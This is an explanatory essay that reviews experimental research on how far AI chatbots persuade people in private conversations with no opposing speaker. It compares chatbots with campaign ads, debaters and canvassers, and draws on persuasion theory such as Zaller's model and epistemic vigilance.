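# Private chatbot conversations and the missing rival speaker in persuasion

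## How rival messages limit persuasion, and what a private chat leaves out

Research on how messages change what people believe, prefer or do developed largely around mass media such as newspapers, broadcast news, election advertising and leaflets. Researchers have often found that one more message moves the average person very little, and competition is a standard explanation. A voter who sees an advertisement for a tax cut will usually also hear someone attack the tax cut. Conversations with AI chatbots are a different setting. One person exchanges messages with one program, often alone and for several minutes, and if the program argues for a position, no opponent is present to answer.

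Hence a worry: a private conversation with an AI is uncontested, because no rival speaker is present, and so it may escape a limit that applies to mass persuasion. "Uncontested" means that a persuasive message reaches a person without any counter-message, which is a message arguing against a claim the person has heard or is about to hear. The word makes sense only with a period attached. A television advertisement is uncontested too, for the thirty seconds it runs. Once the period is explicit, the worry turns out to bundle three claims that need separate evidence:

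1. No counter-message reaches the person during the conversation.
2. No counter-message reaches the person afterwards, in the days or weeks when the new opinion might matter.
3. The lasting effect of the conversation is therefore larger than that of mass media.

A private chat can still include opposing arguments, since the user can object and the chatbot can volunteer the other side. Whether the user hears opposing arguments afterwards depends on their friends, news habits and later searches. The weak point in the comparison with mass media is the assumption that rival messages are what keeps the effects of mass media small. If party loyalty or inattention is the main reason those effects are small, removing the rival changes little.

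### How researchers measure a change of opinion

A persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between people who received a message and a comparison group who answered the same questions without receiving it. Researchers assign people to the groups at random. With enough people, the groups are alike in everything except the message, so a later difference in opinion can be attributed to the message.

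In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, usually for pay, give each one a randomly chosen message and ask them questions about it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran one in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, with 5,198 people from Prolific, an online service for recruiting paid participants. The comparison group watched a video on an unrelated subject. Another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college tuition that a state charges its own residents. The rest discussed the same proposal in writing with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Everyone then rated three immigration policies on five-point scales, and 3,412 of them did so again five weeks later.

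Studies of this kind often express opinion on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A five-step scale has four intervals, each worth 25 points on the 100-point scale, so the chatbot moved average opinion by 0.363 steps, or about 9 points. Everybody may have shifted a little, or a few people a long way, so this average does not mean that 9 people in 100 changed sides. Election studies more often count voters, and there an effect of one percentage point means that one more voter in a hundred backs the candidate.

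A field experiment also assigns messages at random, but in the setting where people would ordinarily encounter them. For example, canvassers might knock on randomly chosen doors, with researchers running a survey weeks later. People still encounter rival messages and distractions, and the message may reach them at a bad time. The two designs also differ in exposure, which is whether and how often a person receives a message. In a survey experiment, researchers put the message in front of participants. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion enforces exposure in this way, and that the results may not hold where people can ignore the message.

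### Receiving, accepting, answering

The most widely used account of how competing messages shape opinion comes from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* and centers on the Receive-Accept-Sample model.

A person must first receive a message, by coming across it and understanding it, and then accepts or resists it. People who follow an issue closely receive more of the messages about it. People tend to resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only, in the words of the course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*, "to the extent that they possess the contextual information" to notice the clash. Someone who does not know which party an argument comes from has less reason to be wary of it.

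Sampling happens when somebody asks for an opinion. In its summary of the book, the Social Science Research Council says people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues and put an answer together on the spot, mostly from whatever ideas are most salient at that moment. Suppose a tenant has picked up five reasons for rent control over the years and five against. A survey question brings only a few of these to mind. If the tenant has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot that supplied four new reasons against, those few will lean against, even though the tenant still remembers all the older reasons. A month later the new reasons will be less salient, and the answer may drift back. The model therefore allows for an immediate effect that later fades, even if no rival speaks.

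Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, proposed a version of the model in which citizens are exposed to two opposing flows of messages whose relative intensity varies over time. Zaller (1992), in *Two-sided information flows*, a chapter of his 1992 book, observes that political communication can be heavily one-sided for a while but is rarely completely one-sided for long. Even during the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales by Ronald Reagan's administration, some Republican senators defended the president, which may have kept his approval ratings from falling further.

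Opposing messages need not reach the same people. A heavily publicized message reaches even those who barely follow politics, while a less publicized reply mostly reaches those who follow it closely. A country's media can therefore carry both sides of an argument while many of its citizens hear only one. For these people, a one-sided chat differs little from what they usually hear, and they are unlikely to encounter a counter-message afterwards.

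Even without a rival speaker, people may resist a message by counterarguing, which means raising objections, aloud or silently, while someone is trying to persuade them. Psychologists have good evidence that engaged citizens can do this. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a reassessment of the book after twenty years, agrees but doubts that they do it often in politics. If listeners seldom object on their own, most of the resistance to a message comes from outside rivals, and removing those rivals matters more than it would if listeners objected freely. Zaller defends the core of the model but concedes that the book understated the opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes.

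### The arithmetic of cancellation

Two messages can each work and still leave public opinion where it was. Let A and B be opposing messages. Reach is the share of the population that receives a message, and effect is the average shift, in points on the 0 to 100 scale, among those who receive it. Then:

net shift = (reach of A × effect of A) − (reach of B × effect of B)

The numbers in this table are invented.

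| Situation | Reach and effect of A | Reach and effect of B | Net shift towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reach | 60%, 4 points | 60%, 4 points | 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 |
| Unequal reach | 60%, 4 points | 20%, 4 points | 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6 |
| B absent | 60%, 4 points | none | 2.4 |

When both messages have equal reach, their effects cancel out and the polls stay flat, so a pollster might conclude that neither message does anything. If the two messages reach people independently of each other, 24 percent of the population heard only A and moved up 4 points, 24 percent heard only B and moved down 4 points, 36 percent heard both and ended where they began, and 16 percent heard neither. If researchers delivered A to one random group and kept it from another, B would reach both groups equally, and the 4-point gap between them would reveal A's effect.

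That gap is 4 points in every row of the table, including the last. A person who hears both messages finishes at the starting point, but without A would have finished 4 points lower. So on this arithmetic an uncontested message persuades no better than a contested one, but its gain remains because nothing offsets it. Reach matters just as much. A chatbot that moved its users by 10 points but reached 3 percent of the population would shift the average by 0.3 points.

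People who worry about private chats often have a stronger claim in mind, that A itself works better on someone who hears no B. The formula leaves this out because it treats each effect as fixed, but research on framing addresses it directly. A frame presents an issue in a way that stresses one consideration over others. For example, one speaker may treat an extremist group's rally as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public safety. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman noted in 2007 that earlier studies had mostly tested frames without opposition. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, published the same year, they gave participants different mixtures of frames on two issues, managing urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the frames' influence but did not eliminate it, and a frame's quality mattered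 more than how often people encountered it. A weak reply therefore cancels little of a strong argument, even when repeated, so a chatbot user loses little protection if the missing rival would have argued badly.

### What 49 field experiments on campaigns found

Experiments in real elections have found small average effects, which suggests that cancellation between rival messages is not the main reason campaigns persuade so few people. Random assignment leaves voters in both groups about equally exposed to the rival, so the rival's influence drops out of the comparison. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 existing studies of American campaigns with nine new ones, covering mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, television and online advertising. For contact within two months of a general election, the best guess from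 the existing studies was one voter persuaded in 800, and the most optimistic reading was one in 175. With the new studies added, personal contact by phone or at the door had an average effect of 0.58 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.50 to 1.66.

In the new studies, a failure to reach voters is unlikely to explain the lack of persuasion. Working America, a canvassing organisation, first enrolled voters in online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that later questions would not seem connected to a visit. Its canvassers then knocked on the voters' doors, confirmed they had the right person, and delivered either a persuasive script or a placebo message. Only people the canvassers had reached received the follow-up surveys. In the randomised experiments with measurements in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

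Kalla and Broockman conclude that campaign contact itself must have had close to no effect near a general election. Defenders of campaigning had long argued that its effects look small only because opponents answer each other. But a rival campaign does not know who is in the treatment group, so it cannot aim its replies there. Its advertising reaches both groups and does not change the difference between them. In the invented example above, the experiment would have measured A's 4 points, whereas these experiments measured roughly zero.

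The same kind of contact worked in other contests. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, canvassing by Working America raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points, measured a week after the visits. In the last week of the campaign the estimate was still 9 points, though too imprecise to rule out zero. Campaigns also had clear effects in the other primaries and in ballot measures, where voters decide on a proposal instead of a candidate. Nearly all of these contests were competitive, so an active opponent does not by itself prevent persuasion. However, voters in these contests had no party label to vote by. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left leaflets about a nonpartisan race for the state supreme court, which also had an effect.

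Timing made the other large difference. Four general election campaigns allow a comparison of early and late contact. The figures are percentage points of support.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, race for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
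| Canvassing, state legislative special election, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Only the effects in the first column of figures are statistically distinguishable from zero. Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern by what voters already know. Early in a campaign, a canvasser can bring up something new or make it more prominent in a voter's mind. By the autumn, the news has carried every side's case for weeks, and voters have already taken in whatever they cared to. They cite Druckman's earlier finding that exposure to both sides of a debate limits, and often eliminates, the effect of stressing one consideration.

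A rival can limit persuasion without answering a particular message, because voters already have the answer in mind. Party labels cannot be the whole explanation, since the canvassers' script named each candidate's party and their August visits in Ohio still had an immediate effect. Competition cannot be the whole explanation either, given the primaries. The evidence best fits the two working together, although it covers only four campaigns and much else changes as election day approaches. In a private chat, no rival speaks, but users who have lived through months of argument about a subject bring the counter-messages with them.

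Persuasion sometimes works even near election day. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote to those who shared its view, telling them that the incumbent Republican senator was not consistently on their side. Many had not realised this, and the mailing shifted the vote by about 4 points. Kalla and Broockman regard such cases as rare, partly because most voters never answer the survey that would identify them. A chatbot user may volunteer the same information in the first minute. If chatbots turned out to persuade where leaflets fail, the reason could therefore be better targeting rather than the absence of an opponent.

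Kalla and Broockman's result has limits. Most of the experiments measured the effect of one additional contact, not of a whole campaign, and many effects too small to detect could add up. There was little evidence on television and online advertising. The result also concerns the choice between candidates, which is probably harder to change than an opinion on a policy.

### Party loyalty, forgetting and inattention

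Three other explanations for small effects have nothing to do with a rival speaker, and a private conversation deals with them very unequally.

Removing the rival speaker does not weaken party loyalty. Fewer Americans than before hold views that pull them towards the other party, so most information about a candidate, whether from a leaflet or a chatbot, only confirms the choice voters would have made anyway. Loyalty gives no protection on subjects without a party line, but the primaries and ballot measures show that persuasion can succeed on those subjects even with opponents present. Opinions that do change may also have little effect on votes. Zaller's 2012 reassessment discusses work by Gabriel Lenz, who found that voters adopt their party leaders' positions on major issues and then give those positions little weight when they vote.

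People forget messages even when no rival answers them. The television advertisements in the table, for Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas, ran many months before the general election, and their effect was gone within a week. People might remember a conversation better than an advertisement, but researchers would have to measure its effect again later to find out.

A chat differs from mass media most in how much attention it gets. An advertisement can play when nobody is watching. The typical participant in the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues typed almost a hundred words to the chatbot over four turns, which is hard to do without taking in some of the argument. With a chatbot, the difficulty is getting people to start the conversation. When Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described different kinds of political outreach to 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain,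 respondents judged openly persuasive contact less acceptable than informational contact, and contact by an AI less acceptable than contact by a human. Those reactions would be a problem for a campaign that invites voters to debate its chatbot, but they are less relevant to an assistant that people already consult for other reasons.

It is therefore risky to attribute the difference between a chatbot's effect in a survey experiment and a campaign's effect in the field to the absence of a rival. Chatbot studies typically also guarantee exposure, concern a policy instead of a candidate, and measure opinion within minutes. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who watched the teacher's video also heard no rival during the session, and the video moved opinion about as much as the chatbot did. To isolate the rival's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a conversation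 or to a fixed text or video, give a random half of each group a counter-message, and question everyone again on the same later date.

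## How much a chatbot persuades when no one answers it

The largest experiments on political chatbots measured how far a chatbot moves opinion when nobody argues the other side. The effects are large compared with those of campaign contact. Most of the experiments also compared the chatbot with a written message, a video or a human persuader, and the chatbot usually persuaded people more. The absence of an opponent is a poor explanation for that lead, because nobody contradicted the alternatives either.

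### Conversation against a fixed text

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with one of 19 language models (the programs that power chatbots), and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for one of 707 positions using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts. Participants could stop after two turns (a turn is one message and its reply) and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

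Instead of a conversation, some participants received a 200-word persuasive message written by one of the same models. The message by GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, moved average opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, a later and larger model, the figures were 6.9 and 3.60. The researchers report that conversation was 41 percent more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52 percent more for GPT-4.5, although 2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1. With either model, the message alone moved opinion about two-thirds as far as the conversation did.

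The cause of the remaining third is less clear. A chatbot can reply to a person's particular doubts, which a text cannot do, but a nine-minute chat also has room for far more argument than a 200-word text. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of interaction from the effect of hearing more argument.

A chatbot's persuasiveness depended considerably on how developers had built and trained its model. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.76 points, against 8.62 for a version from August 2024 that was probably about the same size. For openly available models with an average effect of 7.3 points, training a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies at each turn added 2.32 points. Giving a chatbot information about the user added only 0.43 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the journal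 *Nature*, reports that a chatbot combining every method that helped moved opinion by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start.

### Candidates in three elections

Preferences between presidential candidates moved much less, at least in the United States. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The researchers randomised which candidate the chatbot supported and whether it talked about policy or personality. On a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), the conversations shifted participants' preferences by about 2 to 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate.

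*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), an article from Cornell University, reports that in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Shifts also reached double digits in a test on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which was on the ballot in Massachusetts in 2024.

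According to Waldron, the 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The comparison is loose because the advertisement figures come from other experiments with different participants.

In their replies to referees, Lin and colleagues suggest that the American effect was so small because participants had probably already heard a great deal about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris, so additional facts had less influence. They leave testing this to future research, but two of their results fit the explanation. The chatbot had more success on behalf of Harris, the less familiar candidate. Conversations about the psychedelics measure also produced large shifts in the same country that autumn, so it is unlikely that Americans are simply harder for a chatbot to persuade.

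Other explanations also fit. One referee pointed to political polarisation and the difference between two-party and multi-party systems. A Canadian who starts to like one party less has several others to consider, while an American who starts to like Trump less has, in practice, only Harris. Voters on the psychedelics measure were not choosing between parties, and Kalla and Broockman's field experiments also found larger effects on ballot measures than on general elections.

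Even if earlier exposure is the right explanation, it could work in two ways. Voters might remember the other side's replies to the chatbot's arguments and still be protected by them. Or they might have heard the chatbot's arguments before and found nothing new in them, which would happen even if nobody had ever replied. The American result is consistent with both, but it does show that a private conversation without an opponent can have an effect of only 2 or 3 points.

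### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy proposals, and the typical conversation took 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a program.

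The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public and the best performers invited from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The researchers also hired 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and four of whom had been world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue and did about eight hours of paid research, and the most persuasive could win up to £1,000. Nineteen canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, where the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on behalf of various causes.

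| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, where AI did slightly better than its average over the first three. Among participants who opposed the proposal at the start, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of humans. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no individual person who matched the AI.

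The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could also reread their old conversations, see how far each had measurably shifted the other person, and check what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After eight hours of coaching, their average effect was 1.0 point higher, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked to an AI, to one of 18 canvassers or, in the comparison group, to a chatbot about something unrelated. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had collected over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so the subject was familiar to them, though the firm had presumably not collected that money through typed conversations.

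Hardly anyone campaigns against Save the Children, so a request to donate seldom meets a counter-message, even on the street. It competes mostly with other uses for the money. In this respect, the donation experiment was closer to ordinary life than the political ones, and the AI still had a large lead over the professionals. However, the stake was only one pound, which participants had just received.

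### Thirty-seven claims or twelve

The AI's most obvious advantage was its writing speed. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a slowed AI, which waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about as much as a debater. The slowed AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6. The full-speed AI beat the slowed AI by 4.2 points. Conversations with both lasted about six and a half turns, so the faster AI's advantage did not come from longer exchanges in terms of turns.

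The researchers then counted checkable claims, which are statements a fact-checker could look up, such as a figure for last year's rents. The AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. When the AI was slowed, participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale. This was roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how well the partner understood them or how much they enjoyed the chat. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect and was a better predictor than the number of words.

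This is good evidence that volume matters, but it does not isolate the number of claims as the cause, because slowing the AI reduced its speed, message length and number of claims together. The number of claims alone also does not explain why coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI. They made about 1.6 more claims per conversation after coaching, an increase of 54 percent, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made 12. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive or something besides claims was helping them.

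Hackenburg and colleagues list several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little. A long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Elsewhere, they raise the possibility that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to think of objections. If so, a fast chatbot would weaken the only source of opposition left in a private chat, the user.

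Accuracy made little difference to any of this. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). False claims were about as closely associated as true ones with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot. An opponent who knew the subject could have pointed out some of the errors. Without one, a false claim was likely to go uncorrected at least until the end of the conversation, whether an AI or a human had made it.

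Earlier experiments had already suggested that chatbots persuade by supplying information. Of the eight strategies tested in the 2025 British experiments, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect 2.29 points larger than simply telling it to be persuasive. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to argue without facts. These chatbots mostly told stories instead and were significantly less persuasive. One referee objected that the instruction also ruled out rational argument and critical thinking, so the lack of facts may not explain the whole drop. In Poland, forbidding the chatbot to personalise its arguments made no significant difference.

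### Where conversation added little or nothing

In some experiments, talking to a chatbot was no more persuasive than reading or watching something. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two such experiments with GPT-4 in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on the politics of school teaching with 1,819. The AI always argued against the participant's existing view. One group read a single general message, and another read a single message adapted to their background and beliefs. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case. In a fourth, the AI conducted a motivational interview, a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions that lead people to find their own reasons for changing.

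Most of these treatments moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. The six-turn argument did no better than the single general message, though the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points. The motivational interview was generally the weakest and had no clear effect on immigration.

The amount of information people receive may explain both these results and the British ones. When Argyle and colleagues had another model summarise the main argument each participant had received, the summaries looked much the same for the messages and the conversations. If six turns of conversation make roughly the same case as one good message, they should add little persuasion, and an interview without new arguments should do badly. This explanation is still a guess, since the experiments also differed from the British ones in country, model and subject, and Americans were already deeply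 divided on both subjects.

In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots also persuaded people about as much as videos and advertisements did. In the immigration experiment, the teacher's video moved opinion by 0.349 steps on the five-step scale, nearly as much as the chatbot. Because three minutes is unusually long for a political advertisement, the researchers ran a second experiment with 5,267 people and real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered college tuition for undocumented immigrants, transgender people's access to restrooms, and the minimum wage. Chatbots and advertisements raised the share of supporters by almost the same amount. On the five-step scale, the advertisements moved opinion 0.059 steps more than the chatbots, or about 1.5 points out of 100.

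In those experiments the chatbots wrote little, typically 258 words per conversation in the first and 281 in the second. They were instructed to listen, show compassion and build rapport, in instructions that drew on training material for doorstep canvassers.

Newer models have since broken the tie. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two further experiments with 19,145 people. The first, in August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 on immigration and the minimum wage. On immigration, all four chatbots were more persuasive than a short video by a human advocate. They raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video.

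The rest of the comparison is weaker. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted 13.6 percent of people and the advertisement 5.9 percent. But a technical fault had left the screen blank when the advertisement should have played, so the researchers took its figure from the 2025 experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. Their second experiment, in November 2025, tested even newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but no advertisement. The direct evidence that chatbots now beat campaign videos therefore comes from one video on one issue. Even so, the gap on that issue was wide, and it is consistent with the AI outperforming the canvassers.

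These newer chatbots wrote far more than the earlier ones, with a median of 614 words per conversation in the first experiment and 757 in the second. This fits the idea that writing more makes chatbots more persuasive, although the models and their instructions had also changed.

One result from Chen and colleagues' benchmark counts against a simple version of that account. They gave half of the chatbots the instruction that had worked best in Britain, which was to supply information, and overall it made no difference. It appeared to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5 did much worse with it, shifting 11.0 percent of people compared with 20.4 percent under a plain instruction to persuade. When the researchers had a model rate the conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers was not related to opinion change. Urging the user to act, for example by contacting a state representative, had the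 strongest relationship with opinion change, while directly rebutting the user was associated with smaller changes.

The evidence from those ratings is only correlational, and the causation may run the other way. A chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded, and to rebut someone who is not. A rating of how prominently a conversation features sources also doesn't measure how many claims it contains. Taken together, the experiments support the idea that a chatbot persuades more when it says more, but they give much less support to the idea that telling any model to use facts will make it more persuasive.

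### What the missing rival can and cannot explain

Nobody in these experiments heard from an opponent during the session, whether they chatted with an AI, read a 200-word text, watched an advertisement or typed messages to a world champion debater. The lack of an opponent therefore cannot by itself explain why one group changed its mind more than another.

A little algebra makes the point. Suppose the absence of an opponent adds *c* points to any persuader's effect. If the AI would otherwise have an effect of *a* and the debater an effect of *b*, the experiment measures *a* + *c* for one and *b* + *c* for the other. The AI's lead is then

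(*a* + *c*) − (*b* + *c*) = *a* − *b*

and *c* drops out, whether it is zero or ten points. The AI's 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters has to come from something that differed between them, and the rate at which they produced arguments is the best candidate so far.

The absence of an opponent might help an AI more than it helps a debater, in which case *c* would differ between them and would not cancel. An opponent facing 37 claims has plenty of weak ones to choose from, and exposing two or three might discredit the rest. But no human opponent could answer all 37 in the time available, so the AI might keep most of its advantage. Both outcomes are plausible, and experiments without an opponent cannot show which is right.

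The absence of a rival speaker also doesn't explain why some chatbots persuade so much more than others. No opponent took part in the conversations about Harris and Trump or in those about Canadian and Polish candidates, yet the effects ranged from about 2 points to about 10.

The missing rival might matter in the gap between survey experiments and real campaigns. In the benchmark, a short video raised support for a policy by 13.5 percentage points, whereas Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact near general elections had average effects close to zero. For their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how well such experimental results carry over to real advertising, using unskippable YouTube ads as the example. The median answer was that the real effect would be about 14 percent of the experimental one, though answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent.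 At 14 percent, an effect of 13.5 points would shrink to about 2 points.

Rivals can explain only part of that shrinkage, because survey experiments also guarantee that participants see the message. Chen and colleagues told their participants to pay close attention to the video. Argyle and colleagues expect that their effects might shrink where people are more distracted. Vargiu and Nai mention both competing messages and people's freedom to ignore a source. A rival who reaches both groups narrows the difference between them only by making the original message less effective. None of these researchers tried to estimate how much of the shrinkage each cause explains.

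In one respect, the experiments may understate how much a chatbot persuades people in ordinary life. Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025). People who consult a chatbot for information may not expect persuasion, and may be less on their guard.

Once people start discussing politics with a chatbot, the large effects found in experiments may also shrink less in everyday use than those of advertisements do. Someone who discusses a political question with a chatbot at home is in much the same position as a participant in these experiments, paying attention and hearing from no opponent during the conversation.

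## What still pushes back inside the conversation

With no opponent present, any resistance must come from the user or the chatbot. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the strongest source of resistance is the user's distrust of whoever is behind the chatbot, provided someone gives the user a reason for that distrust.

### How people screen what they are told

People depend on one another for most of what they know, which exposes them to other people's mistakes and lies. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that humans therefore have a set of mental mechanisms for checking what others tell them. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the article, has since argued more broadly against the idea that people are gullible. Believing everything would benefit listeners only if they and speakers always wanted the same thing, as bees in a hive do, and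 human interests seldom match that closely. In Mercier's account, listeners therefore check both the message and its source. They ask whether a claim fits what they already believe and whether the arguments for it are good. They also ask whether the speaker is well informed, cares about their interests and will answer for a mistake.

As evidence, Mercier points to the long record of failed mass persuasion, from Nazi propaganda to campaign leaflets. In Zaller's model, much of that failure is due to rival messages, but Mercier attributes it mainly to the listener. If Mercier is right, the absence of rival messages in a private chat matters fairly little, because the listener still does most of the screening.

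Large shifts of opinion are consistent with Mercier's view, since someone who changes their mind after a good argument has screened it and accepted it. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, which is harder to reconcile with his view.

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, gives two reasons why the screening might let errors through. First, checking the content takes prior knowledge. Readers slow down at a statement that contradicts something they know, even when their task tells them to ignore the contradiction, but a reader who knows nothing about flat-rate income tax has no knowledge that a false claim about it could contradict. Second, checking the source is hard because people take fluent, confident prose as a sign of competence, and a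 chatbot writes that way whether it is right or wrong. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that conversational AI may bypass this vigilance. Both papers are theoretical. Kubsch acknowledges that it is still untested whether people are willing to act on their doubts, especially when an AI is confidently wrong.

### How much users object

Users do object to a chatbot's arguments. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a program that argued for a policy, then asked them whether they had looked for flaws in its arguments, argued back in their heads or thought of contrary information. The answers averaged 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, just below the midpoint, and people who had opposed the policy at the start reported more counterarguing. This is arguably more resistance than Zaller would expect,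 although some participants may have been describing what they think a careful reader does. Opinions still shifted a lot, by about 13 points among people who had no warning of the chatbot's purpose.

Knowing the subject seems to help people resist persuasion a little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures don't measure the AI's whole effect, so they are indirect evidence at best.

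Having heard the chatbot's side before may protect people from persuasion only if they have already dismissed it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with a chatbot instructed to talk them out of it. Participants who had often heard arguments against their theory changed their views about as much as those who had not, but the effect was smaller among those who thought the arguments they had heard were weak. This is relevant to the small shifts in the experiment on Harris and Trump. If voters resemble these participants, knowing the case against their candidate would not protect them much, but having an answer to it would. The pattern is only a correlation, and people may judge a candidate quite differently from a conspiracy theory.

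### Whether long replies crowd out objections

Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that long, rapid messages leave less room for objections, and research on reading AI output lends this some support. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) cites an experiment in which longer dialogue and more information increased cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. It also describes an experiment that varied the length of an AI's explanations. When the AI's reasoning was wrong, people were best at catching the error with medium-length explanations, presumably because short ones gave them too little to check and long ones too much.

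Other evidence suggests the opposite. Readers largely set their own pace in a text chat, and the conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues closed only after four minutes of inactivity. They also note that opinions people adopt without much thought usually fade sooner, yet the AI's effect faded no faster than the human persuaders' effect.

Shorter replies did not weaken debunking either. When Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about 18 factual claims instead of 26. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the longer version, a difference that could be due to chance. In their 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.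 At that rate, making eight or nine fewer claims should have reduced the brief chatbot's effect by about 2.6 points, but the margin of error in the debunking experiment rules out a reduction of more than 1.5. The number of claims may matter less when users have just written down their reasons and the chatbot can address them directly.

None of this settles whether dense text keeps people from raising objections. A direct test would vary only the length or speed of the replies and count the objections.

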